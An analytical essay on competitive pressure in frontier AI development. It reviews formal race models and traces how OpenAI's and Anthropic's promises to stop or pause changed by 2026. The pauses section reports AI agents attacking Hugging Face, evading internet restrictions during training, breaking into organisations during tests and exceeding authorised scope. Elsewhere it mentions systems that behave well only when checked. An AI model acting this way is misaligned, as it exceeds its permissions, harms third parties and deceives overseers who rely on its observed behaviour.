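*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early formal model in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, *c*, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, µ. It chooses a safety effort, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

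A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, and one with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams are racing, µ and *e* are both 1, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start with a safety effort of 0.8. If one team cuts this to 0.79, its chance of winning rises by one percentage point. An extra win is worth 0.8 to it, so it gains 0.008. The cut also adds one percentage point of disaster risk in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, so it loses 0.005. The gain is larger, so the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same. Both keep cutting until they reach 0.5, where the gain from another cut equals the loss. The winner then has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

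With five teams, each expects to win only one time in five, so the added danger from the same cut lowers its expected payoff by just 0.002. The teams keep cutting until safety effort falls to 0.2, which makes the risk of disaster 80%. In general, they choose a safety effort of µ/(*en*), capped at 1, where *n* is the number of teams. Halving the enmity between the original two teams would therefore remove the risk completely. A higher µ also helps, because skill then decides most races and teams gain little by cutting safety.

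More surprisingly, knowing about capabilities can make the race more dangerous. With two teams again, an enmity of 1 but a µ of 2, both teams choose complete safety if nobody knows any team's capability. If each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 33%, because a team that knows it is weak must cut its precautions to have a chance of winning. If everyone knows everyone's capability, the risk is 42%, because a leader with a rival close behind must cut its precautions to stay ahead.

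Both patterns have exceptions. When enmity and µ are low, teams that know everything can be safer than teams that know only their own strength. Extra teams can also reduce the risk if teams know only their own strength and skill matters a lot. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, the formula gives a 3% risk for two teams and 1.3% for five, because the best of five teams is rarely weak.

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is no worse than losing to the most hated rival. We might expect companies to be more careful if they thought a disaster would be far worse than losing.

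### When a bigger disaster does not deter

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that they would not be. He considers two players who could each deploy AGI. Call the value of AGI *V*, the cost of deploying it *I*, the damage from a catastrophe *D*, and the probability that the system is safe π. If the winner takes everything, the two choices are worth:

- Deploy first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
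- Wait while the rival deploys: −(1 − π)*D*

A catastrophe hurts both players equally whoever causes it, so the catastrophe term is the same on both lines and cancels out when a player compares the two choices. A player therefore does better by deploying whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

For example, suppose that π is 80%, *V* is 100, *I* is 10 and *D* is 400. Deploying is worth 80 − 80 − 10 = −10, and waiting is worth −80. A rational player therefore deploys despite expecting a loss, although both players would have been better off if nobody had deployed. With these values of π, *I* and *D*, a player prefers deploying to waiting once *V* exceeds 12.5, but deployment has a positive expected value only once *V* exceeds 112.5. Tan calls the range in between, where players deploy at an expected loss, the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens this range. If *D*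 were ten times as large, the top would rise to 1,012.5 and the bottom would stay at 12.5.

Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A country that decides against a first strike usually survives, so its payoff from waiting is about zero, and the more destructive a war would be, the stronger the reason to wait.

The danger cancels out only if both players would suffer the same damage and have equally safe systems. The rush to deploy also depends on the loser getting much less than the winner, since nobody would hurry if they split the prize equally. But I think the most important assumption is that if one player waits, its rival will deploy at once.

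Suppose instead that the rival needs another year, and that research during that year raises π from 80% to 90%. Waiting is now worth −40, so the player still deploys, because deploying is worth −10. But if *D* is 4,000, deploying is worth −730 and waiting is worth −400, so the player waits. If waiting makes the rival's system any safer, a large enough catastrophe does deter the player from deploying. In Tan's model, safety rises with research time, but he compares the two choices at a single moment.

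Tan limits his result to races already under way. In a RAND study he cites, the players choose before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misalignment is greater than the advantage of going first. The two results differ because players in the two models expect different things of each other.

If each player thinks its own system is safer, a larger potential catastrophe instead gives each more reason to deploy. In the first example, a company that rated its own system 80% safe and its rival's 77% would deploy even if AGI had no commercial value, to keep the rival from going first. Tan cites Dario Amodei and Elon Musk as people who have justified joining the race this way.

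He proposes two remedies. The first is for a regulator to penalize whoever deploys an unsafe system, but not its rival. The right penalty would be 2*D*, which he admits nobody could pay if the harm were global ruin. The second is for the winner to share the prize. In the first example, the loser would have to receive about 47% of it.

### When the threat of a race sustains restraint

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that can watch each other and react. At every moment, each chooses a speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). A safety threshold, which represents how capable a system people know how to handle, rises at a fixed speed *g* that is slower than full speed. There is no danger while both companies stay at or below the threshold. Once either exceeds it, a disaster that would end both companies' profits could strike at any moment, and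 the hazard may rise the further they go above the threshold.

A company's profit grows with its own capability, at a rate α, and shrinks as its rival becomes more capable, at a smaller rate β. If both companies race instead of keeping to the threshold, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β). A company that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more growth, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress continues to hurt it. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the *effective hazard*, the constant hazard that would make racing exactly as costly as the real, changing one:

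| Effective hazard | What the companies do in equilibrium |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | They race, and cannot sustain permanent pacing |
| Between the two amounts | They may race or pace, depending on what each expects |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | They can pace, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium |

In one example α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is 0.5, so the limits are 0.5 and 1, and the effective hazard is 0.9. Both companies would earn more if both paced, but neither can make that happen alone if the other is determined to race. A leader that slows until its rival catches up and then resumes racing earns 0.340 for each unit of its initial profit flow, compared with 0.345 if it races from the start.

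The threat of a race can solve this problem. Each company keeps to the threshold as long as the other does, and races forever if the other exceeds it. For this to work, racing has to be bad enough that both want to avoid it, but not so bad that neither would carry out the threat. The companies also have to start near the threshold. If capabilities are already far above it, waiting for safety to catch up takes so long that even companies that would otherwise keep to the threshold will race.

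More danger makes restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where one company's pause can lead the other to pause too. It makes no difference in Tan's model, where a company's rival deploys regardless of what the company does.

This only works if companies can see what their rivals are doing, but companies use their best models internally before releasing them. If a rival's progress becomes visible only after a delay, a company that breaks away can build a lead during the delay and keep it after its rival notices and starts to race. With a constant hazard of 0.9 and the other settings from the example, pacing is worth 0.40 to each company. Breaking away is worth 0.345 if the rival notices at once, but 0.417 if it never does. The agreement fails if the delay is longer than about 0.6 of the model's units of time, because breaking away is then worth more than pacing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest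 that outside evaluators such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, could shorten the delay by tracking research inside the companies.

That seems to conflict with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that knowledge makes a race more dangerous. But the teams in their model choose their level of safety effort only once and can't respond to anything they see afterwards, so knowing a rival's strength can only affect how much risk they take. Companies that can respond can use the same knowledge to enforce an agreement.

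### How hazard adds up

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, quantifies the race by modeling three companies during a *takeoff*. In his model, this is the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses what share of its computing power to devote to making AI more capable. It devotes another 5% to safety research and uses the rest to serve customers.

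The hazard at any moment is:

λ = (*h* + *k* × speed) × e^(−*S*)

Here λ is the hazard per month, *h* is the danger from using a system of the current capability, and *k* × speed is the danger from building a more capable one. Both *h* and *k* depend on how capable the system is. *S* is the stock of safety knowledge, and e is about 2.718. If a company pauses, its speed falls to zero, which removes the danger from building but leaves the danger from use.

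Gan adds up the hazard over time to get a total, *H*, and the probability of a catastrophe is then 1 − e^(−*H*). A hazard of 1% a month adds up to 0.12 in a year, which gives a probability of about 11%. The probability is slightly less than 12% because the catastrophe can happen only once.

Safety research adds 0.086 to *S* each month, or 1.03 in a year. Since e^(−1.03) is 0.36, a year of research cuts the hazard at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been. A later hazard of 1% a month becomes 0.36%, which lowers the risk over a year from about 11% to about 4%.

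However, a company that slows down also has dangerous systems in use for longer, so delay reduces risk only if researchers learn enough to make up for the extra exposure. Gan finds that if safety research taught them nothing, neither companies racing each other nor companies bound by a common rule would slow down. So even in a model about competition, the benefit of ending the race depends on whether people can learn to make the technology safe.

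### The prize and the hazard each company ignores

Each company in Gan's model tries to maximise:

*U* = e^(−*H*) × e^(−*rT*) × (*B* + Π*p*)

The first factor is the probability that no company causes a catastrophe, and *H* here is the average of the three companies' hazards. The second reduces the value of arriving late, where *T* is the company's arrival date in months and *r* is a discount rate of 0.25% a month. In the last factor, *B* is what the business is worth without commercial leadership, Π is the value of that leadership, and *p* is the company's chance of winning it.

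That chance depends on when everyone arrives. For company *n*, it is:

*pₙ* = e^(−κ*Tₙ*) / (the sum of e^(−κ*T*) over all the companies)

The number κ measures how much a head start matters. Gan's value is 0.075, so each year of head start multiplies a company's odds against a rival by about 2.5. A company that is a year ahead of two level rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with 33% if all three are level.

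Suppose the three companies could each arrive a month later. If they all do, each loses only 0.25% of its payoff to discounting, because their odds of winning stay the same, and each benefits from the whole reduction in hazard. If only one does, it loses another 2.5% because its odds fall, for a total of 2.75%. It also gets only a third of the reduction in hazard, because its rivals' systems are as dangerous as before. Delaying alone is therefore worth it only if the same delay by all three would lower the total hazard by at least 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%, while a rule that delays all three is worth it if it lowers the total hazard by just 0.25%.

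Gan calls part of this gap the *hazard externality*. When one company's haste adds to the danger, all three companies are equally at risk, but the hasty company ignores the two thirds of the harm that falls on its rivals. This externality is much narrower than the one that falls on the public. Gan's common rule sets the pace that is best for the three companies together. It doesn't account for the other people who would die in a catastrophe or for those who would benefit from having AI sooner.

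These are his main results:

| Case | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Speed does not affect who wins the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
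| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The common rule nearly halts capability research. The cut has to be this deep because computing power doubles every six months and research has diminishing returns. Halving capability research's share from 50% to 25% therefore extends the takeoff only from 18 months to 22.

If every company also spent 25% of its computing power on safety, the risk under a common rule would fall further, to 4.1%. For racing companies it would fall only to 53.6%, because they would respond to the lower danger by putting all their remaining computing power into capability research. Drivers similarly give up some of the added safety of better brakes when they respond by following the car in front more closely.

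Publishing everything would have the same effect as the common rule. If every company shared its findings immediately, each company's research would move all three forward together, so none could get ahead and each would bear the full hazard it added. Gan presents this as an ideal case. Real companies publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### Why one company's restraint achieves little

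In the race, the three companies' hazards add up to 1.39, or 0.46 each. If one company slows to the pace set by the common rule, its own contribution nearly disappears, but the other two still contribute 0.92 together if they don't slow down. The probability of a catastrophe would then fall from 75% to about 61%. Gan calculates that the rivals would also slow down somewhat, from 50% of their computing power to 35%, which would bring the probability down to 57%. The total drop from 75% to 57% is only 27% of the reduction that a common rule would achieve.

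Restraint would also put the company about four years behind its rivals, and by the model's formula its chance of winning the prize would be about 1% instead of 33%. Geoffrey Irving is right that each company could stop on its own, but in this model a company that did so would give up almost any chance of leading the industry and leave most of the danger in place.

A promise by all three to slow down would not hold either, because each would gain by breaking it. Gan therefore expects voluntary agreements to fail. The White House Accord of September 2026 lets each company set its own speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race. These predictions depend on an assumption in Gan's model that Fudenberg and Koh don't make, which is that each company chooses its share of computing power once for the whole takeoff and so can't punish a rival that breaks its promise.

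### How far to trust the numbers

Gan describes his numbers as a scenario, not as estimates of the real risk. The 18 months, the 75% and the three companies are judgements from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan based the speed of safety learning mainly on another of the group's judgements, that a system of official safety assessments would reduce the risk from 75% to about 40%. He chose the learning rate at which a 12-month pause would produce the same reduction.

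The 5.8% figure therefore comes from extending a guess about one year of learning to almost six years. Gan assumes that researchers keep learning at the same rate. If they ran out of good ideas after two years, the remaining years would reduce the risk much less, and might increase it. I put more weight on the direction of the result than on its size.

The share of the risk that Gan attributes to the prize depends on which of the two causes of racing he removes first. If he first removes the competition for the prize, the risk falls from 75% to 12%, which is 91% of the reduction the common rule achieves. If he first makes companies count all the hazard they add, the risk falls to 33%, and removing the prize then accounts for 39% of the total reduction. The order matters because the effects of the two causes multiply. A company that ignores two thirds of the harm it causes will take three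 times as much risk for any given gain. Averaged over both orders, the prize accounts for 65% of the reduction, or 44% if the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

Gan cannot always make the model fit. He assumes that racing companies spend 50% of their computing power on capability, then looks for the value of κ that would make them choose this. No value works if the takeoff at full speed is shorter than about 13 months. Each month is then so dangerous that hurrying avoids a lot of exposure to risk, and a company whose rivals spend 50% would do better by going either much faster or much slower. The fit also fails if the risk at full speed is below about 11.8%, because companies would then spend more than 50% even without a prize.

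The race could continue despite these failures. If Gan keeps κ at 0.075 and shortens the takeoff to nine or 12 months, the companies race as fast as they can. But the failures cover cases that many people consider likely. Gan cites median forecasts of nine to 18 months for the length of the takeoff, and the median researcher in the latest AI Impacts survey put the risk of extinction or a similar disaster at 10%, though in answer to a different question.

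### Whether the conclusions are built in

The results of these models partly just restate their assumptions. Gan chose a prize strength that would make his companies race, so his result is not evidence that real companies race for a prize. He acknowledges that his assumed racing speed largely determines how much of the racing incentive he attributes to the prize. Tan's cancellation follows from putting the same catastrophe term in both payoffs. Tan points out that the real race sped up in 2024 and 2025 while experts were warning of disaster, but it would also have sped up if companies didn't believe the warnings.

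However, the models don't all reach the same conclusion. In Tan's model, the prospect of a bigger disaster doesn't change what the players do, but in Fudenberg and Koh's it helps companies hold back. Whether racing leads to recklessness therefore depends on assumptions that people can check, at least roughly, such as whether a rival would really go ahead regardless, how soon a company would notice a broken agreement, and how much safety researchers gain from an extra year.

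Another such assumption is how much a head start is worth. Raghuram Rajan observes that leading AI companies regularly overtake one another, which suggests that a head start may be worth less than Gan assumes. If it were worth half as much, Gan's companies would devote 8% of their computing power to capability instead of 50%, and the risk would be 49% instead of 75%. Much of the danger in his model therefore depends on whether companies believe an early lead will last.

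### When safety wins customers

None of these models includes a commercial reason for companies to be safe, but customers do pay for some kinds of safety. A bank won't buy an assistant that reveals its clients' accounts. Christiano's alignment work on reinforcement learning from human feedback also made chatbots more useful and easier to sell. If safety effort raised a team's score in Armstrong and colleagues' model instead of lowering it, every team would choose complete safety. Gan leaves out companies' revenue from customers, and he accepts that including it could change how fast companies go.

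Customers may not pay for the kind of safety that prevents a catastrophe. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that the market encourages companies to prevent accidents that harm a product's users, but does too little to prevent catastrophes that harm outsiders. He proposes compulsory insurance for these catastrophes. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, so he has an interest in that remedy, but the distinction between users and outsiders doesn't depend on it.

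It applies especially well to a catastrophe that everyone shares. Customers who switch to a more reliable assistant get the full benefit of its reliability, but those who switch to a company less likely to cause a catastrophe are still in danger from all the others, so they have little reason to pay more.

Competition could still help if the same work prevented both kinds of accident. Training that reliably stopped an assistant from deleting a customer's files might also stop a more powerful system from seizing control of its servers. Aguirre and Christiano both doubt this, because training can produce a system that behaves well only when someone is checking, and customers can pay only for the good behaviour they see.

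## Promises to stop: OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's safety policy

Companies in Gan's model break any promise to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic both made such promises while they still had little to lose by stopping. OpenAI said in 2018 that it would leave the race if a careful rival was about to win, and Anthropic said in 2023 that it would pause if its models became too dangerous for its safeguards. Anthropic has since withdrawn its promise, and OpenAI's latest statement of principles omits the one it made. As far as outsiders know, neither company ever acted on its promise.

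### OpenAI's offer to step aside

OpenAI's founders, including Sam Altman and Elon Musk, set it up in December 2015 as a non-profit whose board answered to nobody with a financial stake. In April 2018 OpenAI published a charter with an unusual promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

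In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is a promise of low enmity, and a race in which everyone kept it would be safe. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival was close enough and careful enough, and a company that believes it is the most careful will seldom find a rival that qualifies. The clause also applied only if OpenAI was behind, so while it led, it could go as fast as it liked without breaking the promise.

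OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities to have any influence, and that it expected to need substantial resources. That made the promise harder to keep, since few investors will fund a company to get there and then hand its work to someone else.

### Who could stop OpenAI

Donations did not cover the cost of staying at the cutting edge. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit company under the non-profit's control, and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment. Microsoft invested $1 billion that July and had committed about $13 billion by 2023. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI cited the charter clause and the cap on returns as ways of aligning its incentives with a good outcome. It reasoned that it might be tempted to deploy something catastrophically dangerous if returns were unlimited.

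The non-profit's board could still dismiss the chief executive, and on 17 November 2023 four of its six directors removed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Many of them were also about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Reuters reported that the board had approached Anthropic about a merger before he returned. This may be the closest OpenAI has come to joining a rival, though nobody has shown that the directors had the charter clause in mind.

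There is little evidence that the board dismissed Altman to stop dangerous research, though people often describe it that way. A law firm hired by the new board concluded that the directors had lost trust in him, and that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused the decision. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about safety processes. The episode is therefore weak evidence of whether OpenAI would halt a dangerous project, but much better evidence of who could make it halt. The directors had the legal power, but the staff could leave with their knowledge and Microsoft could hire them. A board that ordered an unpopular halt to training would have faced the same threat.

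Several OpenAI employees who were worried about safety left in 2024. The company had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by July 2023 to a team working on how to control superintelligence. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that OpenAI had put products ahead of safety. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left a month earlier, said he no longer trusted OpenAI to act responsibly as it approached AGI. Resignations like these can warn the public, but they also leave fewer people inside the company to object to its decisions.

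In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The non-profit would have given up control. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI decided that the non-profit would keep control, and it completed the rest of the restructuring in October. The new structure has no cap on returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the shares, and Microsoft about 27%. The Foundation can appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety and security committee can block the release of a model.

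| Period | Legal form | Who could order a stop | Who could resist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | Non-profit | Its board | Staff and donors |
| 2019–2025 | For-profit with capped returns, under the non-profit | The non-profit's board | Staff and Microsoft |
| Since October 2025 | Public benefit corporation, under the Foundation | The Foundation's board and its safety committee | Staff, Microsoft and other shareholders |

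On paper, a non-profit board has always been able to stop OpenAI. Paul Christiano now sits on that board. When the new structure took effect, nearly all of the non-profit's directors were also directors of the company, so they were largely supervising themselves.

### What became of the clause

OpenAI's descriptions of its purpose changed too. Gioino (2026) reports in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that the company removed the word "safely" when it restructured. Willison (2026) found in *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* that the 2024 version kept only one sentence, about ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The 2018 charter had already stated the mission in almost the same words and dealt with safety separately, so these changes matter less than they seem to.

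The principles OpenAI published in April 2026 are stronger evidence of a change, because they leave out the promise to step aside (Euronews, 2026). Altman wrote that month that AGI has a "ring of power" that drives people to do crazy things, and that the solution is to share the technology so widely that nobody holds the ring. heise's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a shift from the charter towards economic benefits. Sharing the technology widely might prevent one company from dominating, but it does not give anyone more time for precautions, as the promise was meant to. The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, so it is unclear whether OpenAI has withdrawn the promise or only stopped mentioning it.

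### Anthropic's promise to pause

Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and in September 2023 the company published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy set out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the levels laboratories use for handling dangerous germs. A model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, for example, would need ASL-3 protections. Anthropic would pause if its models reached a level before the matching protections were in place, and would wait until they were. The company allowed itself an exception for extreme emergencies, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent.

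This promise was stronger than OpenAI's because it applied even if Anthropic was winning. Other leading companies then published similar policies, all of them voluntary, according to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*.

For more than two years Anthropic kept the promise to pause but changed the rules around it. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records the revisions:

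- **October 2024:** A model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help no longer required stronger protections automatically. It led to more testing instead.
- **March 2025:** Anthropic dropped a commitment to define the tests for each level before it built models at the level below.
- **14 May 2025:** Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.

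About a week after the last of these changes, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model with ASL-3 protections. Under its 2023 promise, the company should already have worked out the warning signs for ASL-4. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the 2023 policy was outdated. Anthropic argued for excluding insiders because the main danger came from large numbers of users getting round the safeguards, and a theft by one of a few employees would hardly affect that danger. That argument is sensible, but Anthropic accepted it just before it had to meet the standard.

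### Why Anthropic dropped it

Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026 and removed the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes a board member who preferred flexible responses over "tying [ourselves] to the mast". In Homer, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can't steer towards the Sirens, and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. The policy had never bound Anthropic in that way, because the company's own board could change it at any time.

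Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Gan's model partly supports this, since in it a company that slows down alone achieves little. Anthropic added that this situation had "not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before having to act on it.

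Anthropic's other reason was that the old rules were too rigid. It says it can't yet specify which tests will show that a model is dangerous, or which protections will be enough. It therefore replaced fixed lists of protections with a requirement to make a strong argument for safety. A good argument can address things that nobody foresaw when writing a list. But outsiders can check whether a company has put a specific protection in place more easily than they can check whether its argument is strong, and Anthropic judges its own arguments unless a reviewer or regulator steps in.

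Anthropic did not give up every commitment to delay. It now promises to hold back in two situations, both of which depend on its rivals:

1. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
2. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

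Anthropic would probably lose little by keeping the first commitment. It resembles a strategy in Fudenberg and Koh's example, where the leader waits for its rival to catch up and does almost as well as it would by racing. Knowing when the commitment applies is harder, because Anthropic can't see its rivals' unreleased models and so could rarely be sure that nobody was close behind. The company admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either situation applies.

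### A threshold for runaway research

The policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which can be met in two ways. The first is for Anthropic's models to be able to replace all of its research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which has three parts:

- Anthropic observes or expects AI capabilities to improve twice as fast as they would without significant help from AI, and twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI gave such help.
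- It is plausible that automated research accounts for a substantial part of the doubling.
- If the trend continues, progress seems likely to accelerate further.

Progressing twice as fast means making two years of progress in one. Suppose a developer normally uses three times as much computing power each year as the year before and makes its algorithms three times as efficient, for a gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years would give a gain of 9 × 9 = 81, so a developer that gained 81-fold in one year would have doubled its rate of progress.

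Anthropic revised this definition in April 2026 and again on 8 July. The July change excluded cases in which AI makes research much faster than it would otherwise be but the overall pace is steady or falling. METR, a non-profit evaluator, later examined the company's position as of 15 July. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models of that date were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

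Anthropic, which was then preparing to sell shares to the public, told investors on 2 November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Three days later METR published its measurement of the company's progress, and on 6 November Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in that study, argued that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, she compared the policy with the findings that capabilities at Anthropic were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier and that AI was probably the main reason the faster pace had lasted. Her list of the policy's conditions leaves out the one about further acceleration, though she later argues that the speed-up could compound. She had not seen the unredacted study, so her conclusion depends on METR's judgement about evidence that Anthropic had kept private.

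Anthropic went further on 10 November than it had on 2 November. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a newsletter article that credits a bot as co-author, quotes an amended filing from that day. Anthropic said in the filing that it had determined it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. The day before, Anthropic had written in its safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it was uncertain, but that this model did not appear to meet the threshold. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts expected acceleration.

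Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for the policy, had promised on 5 November to publish Anthropic's own analysis of its pace and its standing under the policy "in the coming weeks", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Zinner found no separate announcement of the determination on Anthropic's news or policy pages by 12 November. Investors who read the risk warnings in an amended share prospectus therefore seem to have been the first to learn of it. They couldn't check it, because Anthropic did not name the future models or say how much acceleration it expected from them.

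### What crossing it requires

Anthropic does not have to pause when it meets the threshold. Under its own plan, it must carry out ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, and test its models systematically for bad behaviour. It must also become better at finding ways round its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to do so, and publish reports on its progress, subject to outside review.

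The policy also recommends much stricter standards for the whole industry. It says a developer at this threshold should make a strong argument that neither a team backed by a leading state nor any insider, including the chief executive, could cause a catastrophe by stealing its models. Christiano wants security of roughly this kind before companies improve their algorithms any further. But Anthropic says it can't commit to these standards alone.

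Under the old policy, the same event in November 2026 would have required Anthropic to show that its safeguards were ready, or stop. The March 2025 edition already listed dramatic acceleration as a threshold and tied it to required safeguards. Anthropic could go ahead with a model past a threshold only if the matching safeguards were in place, with some room for temporary measures, as an earlier edition of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows for ASL-3.

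Anthropic's leaders largely decide for themselves whether to stop. The chief executive and the responsible scaling officer judge whether the company's precautions are adequate. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on rivals being just as dangerous, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body Anthropic created to protect its mission. The Trust elects most of the board, but the seven founders control 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Zvi Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together could overrule the Trust.

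### The stops that did happen

Both companies stopped some of their work in 2026, although neither the charter nor the policy required them to. Several of these stops affected reinforcement learning, a stage of training that has a model practise tasks and reinforces whatever scores well.

| Company | What it stopped | For how long | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning for models near release | Two weeks, announced on 18 August | Its agents' attack on Hugging Face |
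| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | The same attack |
| OpenAI | Other training, testing and tool use with its most capable models | From late September, with no end date | An agent got round internet restrictions during training |
| OpenAI | The public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Indefinitely | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests |
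| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and riskier training environments | Several weeks, for the training environments | Its models broke into three organisations during tests |
| Anthropic | The start of training for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | No incident, according to Amodei |

OpenAI described its August pauses in the post *Path to Astra*, and Reuters relayed the Wall Street Journal's report on GPT-6.1 Astra. Anthropic announced its first stop on 31 August. The Straits Times reported Anthropic's later delay in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*, and added that the company had also held back a model from full internal use and paused general releases of new frontier models.

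All but the last of these stops followed an incident or a failed test. An incident gives managers evidence to show colleagues and investors who would otherwise doubt the danger. It can also make stopping profitable, because Hugging Face could sue over a break-in and customers don't want agents that attack other companies. Trout expects the market to discourage this kind of harm. The stops therefore do not show that a company would pause over a risk that falls mainly on the public and has not yet caused harm.

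Most of the stops with a known length were also short, which kept the losses small. In Gan's model, arriving six weeks later than rivals would reduce a company's expected payoff by about 4%, while safety research during those six weeks would make its systems about 12% less dangerous at each later stage. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, six days after it restarted its largest run, so the August pauses can't have delayed that product by much. OpenAI could lose much more from the late-September pause and the lost release, but it has published no figure for either.

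Anthropic's November delay is better evidence of restraint because no incident forced it. Observer reports that the company owes $70.7 billion for computing and infrastructure in the year to September 2027, or about $8 billion every six weeks. It has to pay this whether or not it trains a new model, but it can use the machines to serve customers during the delay, so the cost of delaying is probably much less than that. Amodei said the company used the delay to move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

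Investors did not obviously object. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% early on the day that Amodei described the delay, though it is hard to infer the cause from one morning's trading. The company had also just raised tens of billions of dollars, which makes waiting easier. It was under public scrutiny too, because METR's study had appeared that month and Amodei had called publicly for a slower pace in September. It is unclear whether a company with less money and less attention would have done the same.

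### Eroded by competition, or revised in good faith

The case that these promises eroded starts with their timing. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic was worth about $4 billion when it made its promise and $380 billion when it dropped it, but accepts that this doesn't prove money caused the change. Still, Anthropic mostly loosened its rules on when to stop as it came closer to triggering them, and OpenAI's promise to step aside weakened in the years when its investors had the most to lose from it.

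There is also good evidence that the old rules did not work well. Anthropic wrote them before anyone had built the models they covered, and some of the early triggers now look arbitrary. It published its revisions and explained many of them. Some made the company easier to hold to account. Since April 2026, for example, the Trust has been able to demand an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports. A company that only wanted to escape scrutiny would have had little reason to add that power, or to let METR study its internal data.

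The two explanations can be reconciled, because Anthropic itself gives competition as its reason for dropping the promise. Its leaders may have sincerely believed that pausing alone would make the world less safe. If so, they dropped the promise because competition made them think keeping it would be wrong. Better motives would not have changed that decision, but a rule binding their rivals might have.

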